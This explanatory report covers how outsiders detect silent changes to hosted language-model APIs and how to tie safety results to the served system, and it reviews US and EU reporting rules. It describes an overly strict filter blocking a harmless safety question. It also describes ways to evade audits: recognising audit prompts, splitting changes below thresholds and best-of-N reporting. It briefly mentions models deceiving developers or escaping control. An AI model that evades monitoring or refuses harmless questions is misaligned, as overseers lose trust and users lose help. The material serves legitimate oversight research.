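| Repeated benchmark (100 algebra questions) | Accuracy on each question | 0.88 (0.80–0.94) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of the answers | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) | $0.14 |

The repeated benchmark did better here than one might expect, and its interval overlaps with that of log probability tracking. One reason is that the researchers compared accuracy question by question, so gains on some questions couldn't cancel losses on others. Log probability tracking has a clearer advantage for very small changes. It could reliably detect the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas the benchmark could do so only when a sixteenth were removed, and model equality testing only when half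 were. Log probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it costs over 2,000 times less than the benchmark, which matters most to anyone monitoring many services.

The researchers used it to monitor 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. A test at the 5% level would be useless, because 8,760 hourly tests a year would produce about 440 false alarms per service. They instead compared each day's readings with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was both large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or a little under one per service per year. All but three affected models with published weights, where customers might have expected more stability. The rule flagged no changes on the 19 OpenAI services.

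Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes, so the false alarm rate in practice is unknown. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

The main weakness of this method is that most services don't reveal the probabilities. Of the 710 services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) revealed them. Providers can also make single-token requests harder. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. At the prices above, this minimum would make each request about twelve times as expensive, but a year of hourly checks would still cost less than $2.

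### Inputs where two tokens tie

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get much of this sensitivity from text alone. They look for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, which they call border inputs, and send them with the temperature at zero or as low as the service allows.

If only two tokens are in contention, *g* is the gap between the scores that the model gives them, and *T* is the temperature, the leading token appears with probability

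$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose the two tokens are tied, so that *g* is 0 and each appears half the time, and a small update then moves *g* to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's share rises from 50% to 51.2%, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 99.3%, and a few requests are enough to detect the change. If one token was already well ahead, with *g* going from 1 to 1.05, that token appears practically every time at this low temperature both before and after the update, so the auditor can't detect the change. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become impossible to detect with ordinary prompts, but almost any small change becomes easy to detect with tied prompts.

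Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers attribute them to rounding and to small variations between runs. They find ties by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping any that produce more than one answer. Finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests on most services. They choose five of these prompts, record 50 answers to each as a reference, and then send each prompt three times at each later check.

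Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. If five prompts behave independently, this will happen on all five only about one time in 1,000.

In a larger set of laboratory tests, which covered nine models and included some even smaller changes, this method scored 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at the same cost, and 0.88 when the researchers spent $67. Tracking probabilities was still slightly better where it was possible.

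The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial services. They also checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of them matches an entry in Together AI's public change log. According to the log, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per service per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. But eight is a small number, and the researchers searched only cheap services, so this doesn't show that changes have become more common, or how often the most expensive models change.

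### What an alarm establishes

If a test like this is positive and chance is an unlikely explanation, the distribution of outputs has changed, but the test doesn't show why. One of the 37 alarms in the 2025 study came from a free model on a host called Chutes. The tokens in the replies had changed but their probabilities had not, so the researchers suspected a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. In the 2024 audit, Perplexity's answers varied less than those of Meta's original model. Compression, a different model, or the right weights run at a lower temperature than the auditors had requested could have caused this.

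An alarm also doesn't show that the model has become worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on a programming test, with distance explaining about 39% of the variation in accuracy. Customers whom Together AI moved from a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-weight one may well have got better answers, but they were no longer getting the model that earlier test results described.

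A test sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that make no practical difference. After an alarm, it makes sense to repeat the check and then run a slower test of whatever the customer or regulator cares about, such as accuracy at a certain job or the rate of harmful answers. The slower test might take 1,000 questions or more, but it is needed only after an alarm instead of every day.

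Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* for monitoring the required property directly, by continually estimating the risk that a deployed system violates a stated limit on safety or fairness. Someone has to define that limit first. They recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others, and the developer replied that it was fair by another definition. A test showing that COMPAS had changed would not have shown either side whether the change was an improvement.

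### Changes that monitoring misses

No alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because a service can change in ways that these tests don't pick up.

A change that affects only a few requests is especially hard to detect. If a fraction *f* of requests goes to a different model, the average score moves by only *f* times the difference between the models' scores, so detecting the change takes 1/*f*² times as many questions as it would if every request were affected. For a change that affects a fifth of requests, that is 25 times as many. Model equality testing has the same weakness. When Cai and colleagues tested samples with 20% of the answers from a compressed model and the rest from the original, the test detected the change no more often than it raised false alarms.

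Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 affected only 0.8% of requests. An auditor who sent 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of receiving at least one affected answer, and would have needed about 370 requests to raise that chance to 95%. These figures assume that each request had an independent chance of being misrouted, but the error tended to affect the same users repeatedly, so an auditor with one account could have sent thousands of requests without receiving an affected answer. A provider may also test a new version on some customers first, or serve different versions to different regions and price plans. Auditors can reduce the risk of missing a change by using several accounts, locations and times of day, but they only learn about the service that their own accounts receive.

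Tests of only the first token can miss a change that shortens long answers. Tests run through the API will miss a new system prompt in the chat app. Comparing each day with the day before, as the 2025 study did, can miss a new version that a provider introduces gradually over several weeks, because consecutive days differ too little. Comparing each day with a fixed reference sample from the start would catch it.

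Some services hide a model's reasoning. On two Amazon services, Chauvin and colleagues couldn't use border inputs because the first token the model wrote was part of its hidden reasoning. An auditor could still compare the visible answers, but would also have to pay for the hidden tokens.

A provider's terms of service may also restrict benchmarking or automated queries, and an auditor who ignores them could lose access or be unable to publish the results. Regulators can get around these restrictions with legal powers that researchers and customers don't have.

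### If the provider recognises the audit

All of these methods assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like anyone else's. A provider that recognised them could answer them differently, so the auditor would be measuring a service that nobody else receives. Public benchmark questions and identical hourly prompts are easy to recognise, so customers have good reason to test with their own tasks, since requests that resemble ordinary work are harder to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that special treatment could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

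Something similar has reportedly happened outside language models. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform look cleaner than it was.

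The paper, from August 2026, proposes an audit in which the provider can't see which questions count. It deals with systems that give yes-or-no decisions, such as approving a loan, and checks whether two groups of people get a "yes" at similar rates. Suppose the true gap between the groups is *d* and the regulator tolerates a gap of *ε*. In an ordinary audit, a dishonest provider sees every question and needs to falsify at least

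$$(d-\varepsilon)\times n_{\min}$$

answers to pass, where *n*_min is the number of people in the smaller group. If the audit covers 400 people, split equally, and the gap is one percentage point too large, two false answers are enough.

In the proposed audit, the provider and the auditor first agree on a much larger set of candidate questions. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it can't change them later. The auditor then looks up the answers to a random selection using private information retrieval, which lets someone read database entries without revealing which ones. The provider therefore can't falsify only the answers the auditor will read. If there are 10,000 candidates, also split equally, it has to falsify 50 answers to bring the gap in the whole set down to the limit. It has to falsify some more to be safe, because the auditor's random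 selection might show a larger gap than the whole set does.

To catch false answers, the auditor includes some questions, called canaries, for which it already knows the system's real answer, perhaps from using the public service as an ordinary customer. With *k* canaries, the chance that at least one exposes the provider is

$$1-\left(1-q\,\frac{m}{N}\right)^{k}$$

where *m* is the number of falsified answers among *N* candidates, and *q* is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. In experiments on three datasets, hiding the selection roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. With 50 canaries it rose from 68% to 90% in a test for racial differences in predictions of reoffending. In a test on hate speech, where one group was very small, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

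The doubling depends on how cautious the provider is. The researchers set the tolerance at half the true gap, but their reported numbers of false answers assume a provider that removes the entire gap to be safe. A provider that accepted a roughly even chance of failing could stop at the tolerance. It would then falsify about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries would be no more likely to expose it. The theorem behind the method gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass with high probability, but it doesn't prove that a provider willing to take more risk would need that many.

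The guarantee is narrower than "manipulation-proof" suggests. The provider can't tailor its answers to the hidden selection or change them once it has committed, but it can still falsify answers across the whole candidate set. The method also requires a regulator who can make the provider take part, a candidate set that resembles real use, and canaries that the provider can't identify.

Godinot and colleagues expect the approach to work for other measures of fairness and for systems that choose among more than two answers, but they don't claim that it can identify a model. A provider could answer the entire candidate set with one model and serve the public with another. Only the canaries could reveal this, and only if the auditor had collected their answers from the service the public uses.

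## How can a result be tied to the system people use?

Outside tests can show that a service has changed since last month, but confirming that it is the system a developer tested requires a chain of custody from the provider.

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model and wants to know whether a safety score in the model's system card applies to the answers it received this morning. The card has to list a fixed identifier that can only ever refer to the tested system, and this morning's responses have to carry the same identifier. The hospital also needs proof that the identifier in the responses is correct, because the provider writes it and could write anything. Finally, it needs a dated record of changes made since the test, since the provider may have replaced a filter or a system prompt without changing the identifier.

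### What nine providers disclose

In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall measured how much of this chain is public. They studied nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). They asked 29 questions about each of the nine companies, on topics such as version names, change logs and safety tests, and four separate questions about each host.

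The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study and the researchers couldn't check everything there.

| What the company does | Companies (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Publishes a change log or release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
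| Documents a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its change log | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders trace a response back to the safety tests of the model that wrote it | 0 |

Anthropic alone names the snapshot it tested, and the researchers consider even this only partly satisfactory. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so not every score describes the released model.

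When a result can't be tied to the system people use, it is usually because the exact model version isn't identified, as with GPT-5. OpenAI's system card gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced which scores, so a customer who pins a dated version can't tell whether the safety results apply to it.

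One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked the scores against more than 270 entries of evidence but didn't score the companies independently, so we don't know how often two raters would disagree. The paper is also inconsistent about how many companies' change logs describe changes in behaviour, giving both three and four. These weaknesses matter most for the ranking. Cohere has one point fewer than OpenAI but a slightly higher percentage, because two of the questions didn't apply to it.

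The zero in the last row is more reliable because the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and programming references for counterexamples, and a single one would have disproved it. A separate audit of 13 providers, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, also found no complete chain.

Six of the nine companies also restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either explicitly, as Cohere does, or through broad rules against using the service to build competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a rule, and according to news reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who run benchmarks in good faith for research or auditing.

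### Dated snapshots and content hashes

A dated model name is the cheapest way to link a test to a service. It protects customers from a planned switch to a newer model and gives readers of a report a specific version to ask for. The provider's main expense is keeping old snapshots available. But readers have to trust the provider that the name is accurate, and it may not cover the system prompt, the filters or the numerical precision.

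Even an undated API name is better than a product name. Google (2026) states that it tested Gemini 3.5 Flash through the Gemini API, under the name gemini-3.5-flash and with default sampling settings unless otherwise noted. The scores therefore describe a service programmers can use, but a reader a year later would still have to trust that the name pointed to the same snapshot.

A content hash ties a name to a particular file. It is a string of a few dozen characters that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and with a secure method nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same hash. Two people who each have a copy of a model's weights can confirm that the copies are identical by comparing their hashes.

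Replicate uses content hashes to identify the models it hosts, and keeps old versions available under their hashes. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that Replicate is serving a bit-for-bit identical version. No other company in their study offered an equivalent. Identifying models by hash would prevent what happened with deepseek-chat, where one name covered ten successive models. Customers still have to trust Replicate to some extent, because they get the hash from the company and can't recompute it from the files on its servers.

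A hash covers only the data it was computed from. If a provider hashes the weights and then edits the system prompt or loosens a filter, the hash stays the same. For example, Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to write shorter answers lowered its score on one evaluation by 3%, but would not have changed a hash of the weights.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a fuller record for AI that helps assess grant applications. The funding agency publishes the approved hashes of the model, prompt template, scoring rubric and software that runs the model. It signs this list and stores it in a public log, so it can't quietly redefine the approved system later. A similar list for a chatbot would need to include its filters, tools and router. Each part should have its own hash. A single combined hash would change after any edit, so readers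 couldn't tell whether the provider had corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt or replaced the model.

Hashing a secret model can reveal something about it. If people suspected that a company was selling a renamed copy of a public model, they could hash the public model and compare. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by combining the model, *m*, with a secret random number, *ρ*:

$$\text{com} = \text{Commit}(m;\rho)$$

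Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a commitment must be hiding, meaning outsiders learn nothing about the model from it, and binding, meaning the provider can't later claim that it stood for a different model. A provider can therefore publish a commitment on the day of a test without revealing anything about the model. The commitment becomes useful when the provider can prove that the committed model is the one answering requests.

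### Hardware that attests to its software

One way to prove that a result comes from the system people use is to run the model in an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an enclave can show outsiders which program it is running, a process called attestation. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The chip then signs the hashes together with a random number from the customer, which stops the provider from reusing an old report. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

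The customer also needs to know what program the expected hashes stand for. Ideally, anyone can build the program from its published source code and get exactly the same file. Otherwise, the customer can tell that the enclave is running the same program as yesterday, but not what the program does.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how enclaves could complete the chain of custody. The auditor's test and the developer's model run together in one enclave, which signs a statement linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the result. This statement goes into a public log. A second enclave runs the model for the public. It loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the log, and it signs each response together with the model's hash and the test result. A customer could then trace a response back to the test, which none of the nine companies Abraham and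 Bucknall examined made possible.

The cost of this at commercial scale is uncertain. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, which ran a small Llama model, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without an enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The difference was mostly because their enclaves had no graphics processor, and they estimate that suitable hardware could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost. Trask and colleagues cite a much lower figure from the chipmaker NVIDIA, less than 5% extra computing. Their own pilot used a single graphics processor, and they leave the largest models, which need many connected machines, to future work.

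The prototype also had to use a compressed copy of the model. The design lets an auditor test such a copy and apply the result to the full model, because an enclave has certified that the copy was made from it. This certification does not prove that the two behave alike. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the full model scored 54.6% or 58.9% (the paper gives both figures).

With attestation, the customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and the attestation covers only what the enclave hashes. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems in one such system, eight of them serious. One problem was that the system loaded some settings after the hashing, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run harmful code while the attestation still looked correct. An AI service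 that loaded its system prompt or filter rules after the hashing could also change them without changing its attestation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The proof relies on mathematics, so customers don't have to trust a chip. As Luck and colleagues describe it, a provider first commits to a model and proves to an auditor that this model achieves the required score. The provider then proves to the customer, with each answer, that the same model produced that answer. The customer never sees the weights, and the provider can't switch models without failing the proof.

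These proofs are far too slow for ordinary use. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading system, zkLLM, can handle models with up to 13 billion weights and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts the time to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the calculation. Its security argument depends on telling apart models that behave differently, so the method offers less protection against a substitute that behaves almost the same as the original.

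Another way to save time is to prove only a few answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to its model in advance and sends each answer with a commitment to the scores behind its choice of tokens. An auditor later picks answers at random, and the provider must produce proofs for them. If the provider uses a substitute model for 5% of answers, an audit of 60 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one from the substitute. Rarer substitutions are harder to catch, as they are for outside monitors.

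The statement being proved has to include the system prompt and filters, or the proof will apply only to a bare model that the public doesn't use. Even a valid proof doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new questions. Luck and colleagues made a model that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed ten cryptographic or hardware methods that protect customers against a provider. Customers can't adopt any of them without the provider's cooperation.

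### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that outside testing normally requires one side to take a risk. Either evaluators send the developer their secret questions, which could end up in its training data, or the developer hands over its weights. In the pilot, both the questions and the weights went into an enclave on Google's cloud service, where neither side could see the other's material.

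OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the nonprofit's part in a project to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Two organisations ran tests through its software, PySyft. AVERI, a research institute, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, in 2024, had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

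Each side may hide parts of its code from the other. Ideally, PySyft checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave, and nothing runs until both sides agree. But Google's engineers couldn't remove all the proprietary code from the software that runs Gemini, so this check didn't cover everything. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system in the enclave, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

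Trask and colleagues report these limits themselves. They argue that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker don't collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test, so the evaluators had to trust it more than that condition alone would require.

The pilot doesn't establish that the tested model is the public one, and Google DeepMind didn't claim it would. The pilot's stated aims were to keep the questions and the weights secret. The technical report describes no step that compares the weights in the enclave with those behind the public API. The model's name isn't enough to identify the weights, because it has referred to more than one release. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*, for example, gives results for a preview version.

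Google could tie a result to the public system by publishing a commitment to the weights it tested and serving the public from enclaves that check their weights against it, as Schnabl and colleagues propose. Evaluators could get weaker evidence with far fewer resources. While the test enclave was running, they could collect several hundred answers to harmless prompts, send the same prompts to the public API, and compare the two sets statistically. If the sets matched, the two models were probably very similar on that day. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the public service might have a filter or system prompt that the test enclave lacked.

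### Which evidence survives an update

Even with a complete chain of custody, the provider will sooner or later change something, and the hashes will stop matching. The old results may still be useful, because customers care about behaviour more than identical files. Zhou and colleagues define an honest service partly by the condition

$$D\big(S(x),\,M^*(x)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

for every request *x* in a given range of uses. Here *M\** is the model the customer is paying for, *S* is the system that actually answers, and *D* measures how much their answers differ. An updated system can meet this condition for some kinds of request and fail it for others.

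Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers a way to work out which results still apply. For a result from one study to support a claim about something else, the result and the claim must match in five respects: the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Any difference requires separate evidence that it doesn't matter.

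Suppose someone finds a wording that gets dangerous chemistry questions past a provider's safety filter, and the provider installs a stricter filter that evening. The model's weights, system prompt and tools stay the same.

| Earlier result | After the filter changes |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, tested with the filter off | Still valid |
| Scores in mathematics and history | Valid if a small sample shows that the filter leaves such questions alone |
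| Share of dangerous chemistry questions blocked | Test again |
| Share of harmless chemistry questions blocked by mistake | Test again |
| Expert attackers' failure to get past the filter | Test again, because a new filter can have new weaknesses |

The first row applies only if the weights are the same, which separate hashes for each part of the service would help show. How much the provider has to retest also depends on how it reported the original results. Reynolds shows that an average can hide distinctions that a later claim depends on. A single refusal rate for all subjects would now be out of date, but if the provider published a rate for each subject, it may need to replace only the one for chemistry.

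A narrow retest can be fairly small. A filter that lets through 1% of attacks would block 300 independent attacks in a row only about 5% of the time, so blocking all 300 is good evidence that a filter lets through less than 1%. This holds only for attacks like those in the test, and real attackers will invent others.

### Three triggers for one new filter

Official rules often require a new assessment after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining these words precisely. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers. A *capability trigger* requires a full re-evaluation when benchmark scores move by more than a set amount, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or the system gains a new dangerous capability. A *drift trigger* requires the provider to update its documentation when answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a set amount.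 A *component trigger* requires a log entry within a fixed time whenever the provider changes a part such as a prompt, filter, tool or router.

The new chemistry filter would set off the component trigger immediately. Customers would learn that the filter had changed even if they noticed no difference.

Whether a new filter would set off the drift trigger depends on the mix of prompts. If 20 out of 1,000 prompts concern chemistry and the filter blocks ten more of them, only 1% of the answers change. With a threshold of 2%, the trigger would not go off, even though the filter had started to block half of the chemistry questions. Separate thresholds for sensitive subjects would catch this.

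The capability trigger could require too much retesting. If the new filter raised refusals on the safety prompts from 80% to 95%, that would presumably count as a significant change, and the provider would have to repeat the full evaluation, including tests done with the filter off, whose results can't have changed. After a change in refusals, it would be more sensible to repeat only the tests whose results depend on the filter. Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative, so the proposal leaves room for this kind of adjustment.

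### Gaming the thresholds

Providers might train their systems to give stable answers to the prompts that the triggers use, even as their behaviour on other prompts changes. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this problem and suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they don't expect either to solve it completely.

A provider could also divide a large change into small ones. If the threshold is 5 points and each of five updates lowers a safety score by 2 points, the score falls by 10 points without setting off the trigger. As in outside monitoring, the remedy is to compare each update with a fixed baseline, in this case the last fully evaluated version.

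A provider can also use best-of-N selection to avoid the trigger. Suppose the old score is known precisely, the new test has a standard error of 3 points, and the true score has fallen by 6. A single test will show a fall of less than 5 points about 37% of the time. If the provider runs three independent tests and reports the best score, the chance that the reported fall stays below the 5-point trigger rises to 75%. The rule therefore needs to limit how many times the provider may run the test, or an outside evaluator needs to run it.

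The component trigger is harder to game because it has no threshold. But it relies on the provider to report its own changes, unless outsiders can compare hashes.

### Urgent repairs

The other main objection is that retesting would delay urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025. Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to complain about the cost of compliance and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and reassessing changes, though they don't claim that AI carries the same risks.

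The component trigger doesn't have to delay repairs, because the provider can install a repair first and log it afterwards. Changes that only add restrictions, such as a stricter filter, could also be retested after installation, perhaps within a few days. Loosening a filter or adding a powerful tool is rarely urgent, so the provider can reasonably finish the relevant tests first.

The deadline for urgent repairs still matters because a stricter chemistry filter might stop a parent from finding out what to do after a child has swallowed bleach. The provider wouldn't know until it tested the filter on harmless questions.

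## What do laws and official rules require?

Laws now require some developers to report safety results, and to report again when a model changes. These requirements apply only to the largest models and mostly concern catastrophic risks. The US laws let developers decide which changes are big enough to report.

### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers must publish a "transparency report" by the time they release such a model. If a developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing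 this information meets the requirement.

The law requires a large developer to summarize only the assessments done under its own framework, a public document that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The developer can't entirely leave out a bad result from one of these assessments, but it can summarize with an average that hides a serious weakness. The developer also chooses the tests and thresholds in the framework. If its researchers run some other test and the model does badly, the law doesn't clearly require the developer to report the result.

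The report must give the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses, among other things. The law doesn't require the report to say which snapshot was tested, the test settings or the number of runs, so a developer could comply without telling readers whether it had tested the released version.

"Catastrophic risk" covers only the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Most of the best-known disputes about AI test results fall outside this definition. The reporting duty would not have applied to the 23 coding problems OpenAI left out when testing GPT-5, or to the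 special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on a leaderboard.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same reporting rules as California's law. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The office could, for example, require developers to identify the model snapshot they tested.

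Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes as the first state law to require outside audits of AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires machine-readable summaries of safety results, which should make it easier for researchers to compare one report with the next.

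| Rule | Who receives the safety results | What calls for a new report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public, in summary | A new or "substantially modified" model | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public, in summary | A new or "substantially modified" model | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The public, in summary | A new or "substantially modified" model | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
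| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mainly the EU's AI Office | A new model, or a change that undermines the case for its safety | August 2025 |

The Illinois Act delays the duty to have a framework until 2028, although DLA Piper mentions a later start only for the audits. The delay will make little difference to a company that already publishes a framework under California's law.

### When true numbers make a misleading statement

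All three states forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. This rule could apply to selective disclosure and composite results because it covers misleading statements as well as false ones.

If a developer combines results from different versions of a model in one table, the table could show passes in tests for help with weapons, autonomous hacking and attempts to escape control even though no single version passed all three. A state attorney general could argue that the table is misleading, and the developer couldn't rebut that just by proving that each score was genuine.

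The ban has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so honesty alone is not a defence. If the developer had reused old scores because it was short of time, a court would have to decide whether that was reasonable, and the developer's motives would matter.

Developers don't usually have to report a bad test result as a safety incident. California requires them to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and New York and Illinois within 72 hours. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but not deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. This exclusion is sensible, since otherwise the developers that looked hardest for deception would have the most incidents to report. But it leaves the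 public dependent on the developer's summary to learn about such a result.

The states will also receive some information that the public won't. Large developers must send officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. California, New York and Illinois exempt these summaries from their public records laws. An alarming result from a model that only employees use could therefore stay confidential.

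### Which changes count as substantial

The laws don't define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial enough to require a new report, so two companies could make the same change and legally reach different answers. Still, outsiders can read the criteria, and a developer that ignores its own framework can be fined.

The wording suggests that legislators were thinking mainly about training. They refer to a modified version of a *model*, and they include "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" in the computing power used to make one. A new snapshot served under an old alias could easily qualify as a modified version. But a developer has a good argument that a new system prompt, filter or router needs no new report, because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

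That argument is weaker for filters that protect against catastrophic risks, because the law requires developers to describe such protections in their frameworks and to follow those frameworks. A developer that promised to block dangerous chemistry questions and then quietly removed the filter might be violating its own framework, and any later claim that the filter was in place would be false. But if the framework mentioned only "appropriate safeguards", an attorney general would have a much weaker case.

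Ordinary changes to behaviour have no comparable protection. For example, California's law would not clearly have required a new report when Anthropic told Claude Code to write shorter answers.

### What the European Union's regulator sees

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, and keep technical documentation that includes the results. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it.

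The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must send the AI Office a detailed Model Report before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers the model's risks and behaviour, the protections against those risks, and outside evaluations. The Code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office should therefore learn of an unfavourable result, but customers may not.

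Confidential reporting lets a regulator read material that would be dangerous to publish. But the public then depends on the regulator having enough experts to notice what a report leaves out. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned about this when the Commission published it in July 2025. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and worried that nobody there had the job of following developments in the most advanced AI.

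The Code is more specific than the state laws about when to reassess a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must go through the full risk assessment before releasing a new model or making a significant update. The Code calls for an updated report if something has materially undermined the case that the model's risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer could do this. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they choose and justify in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

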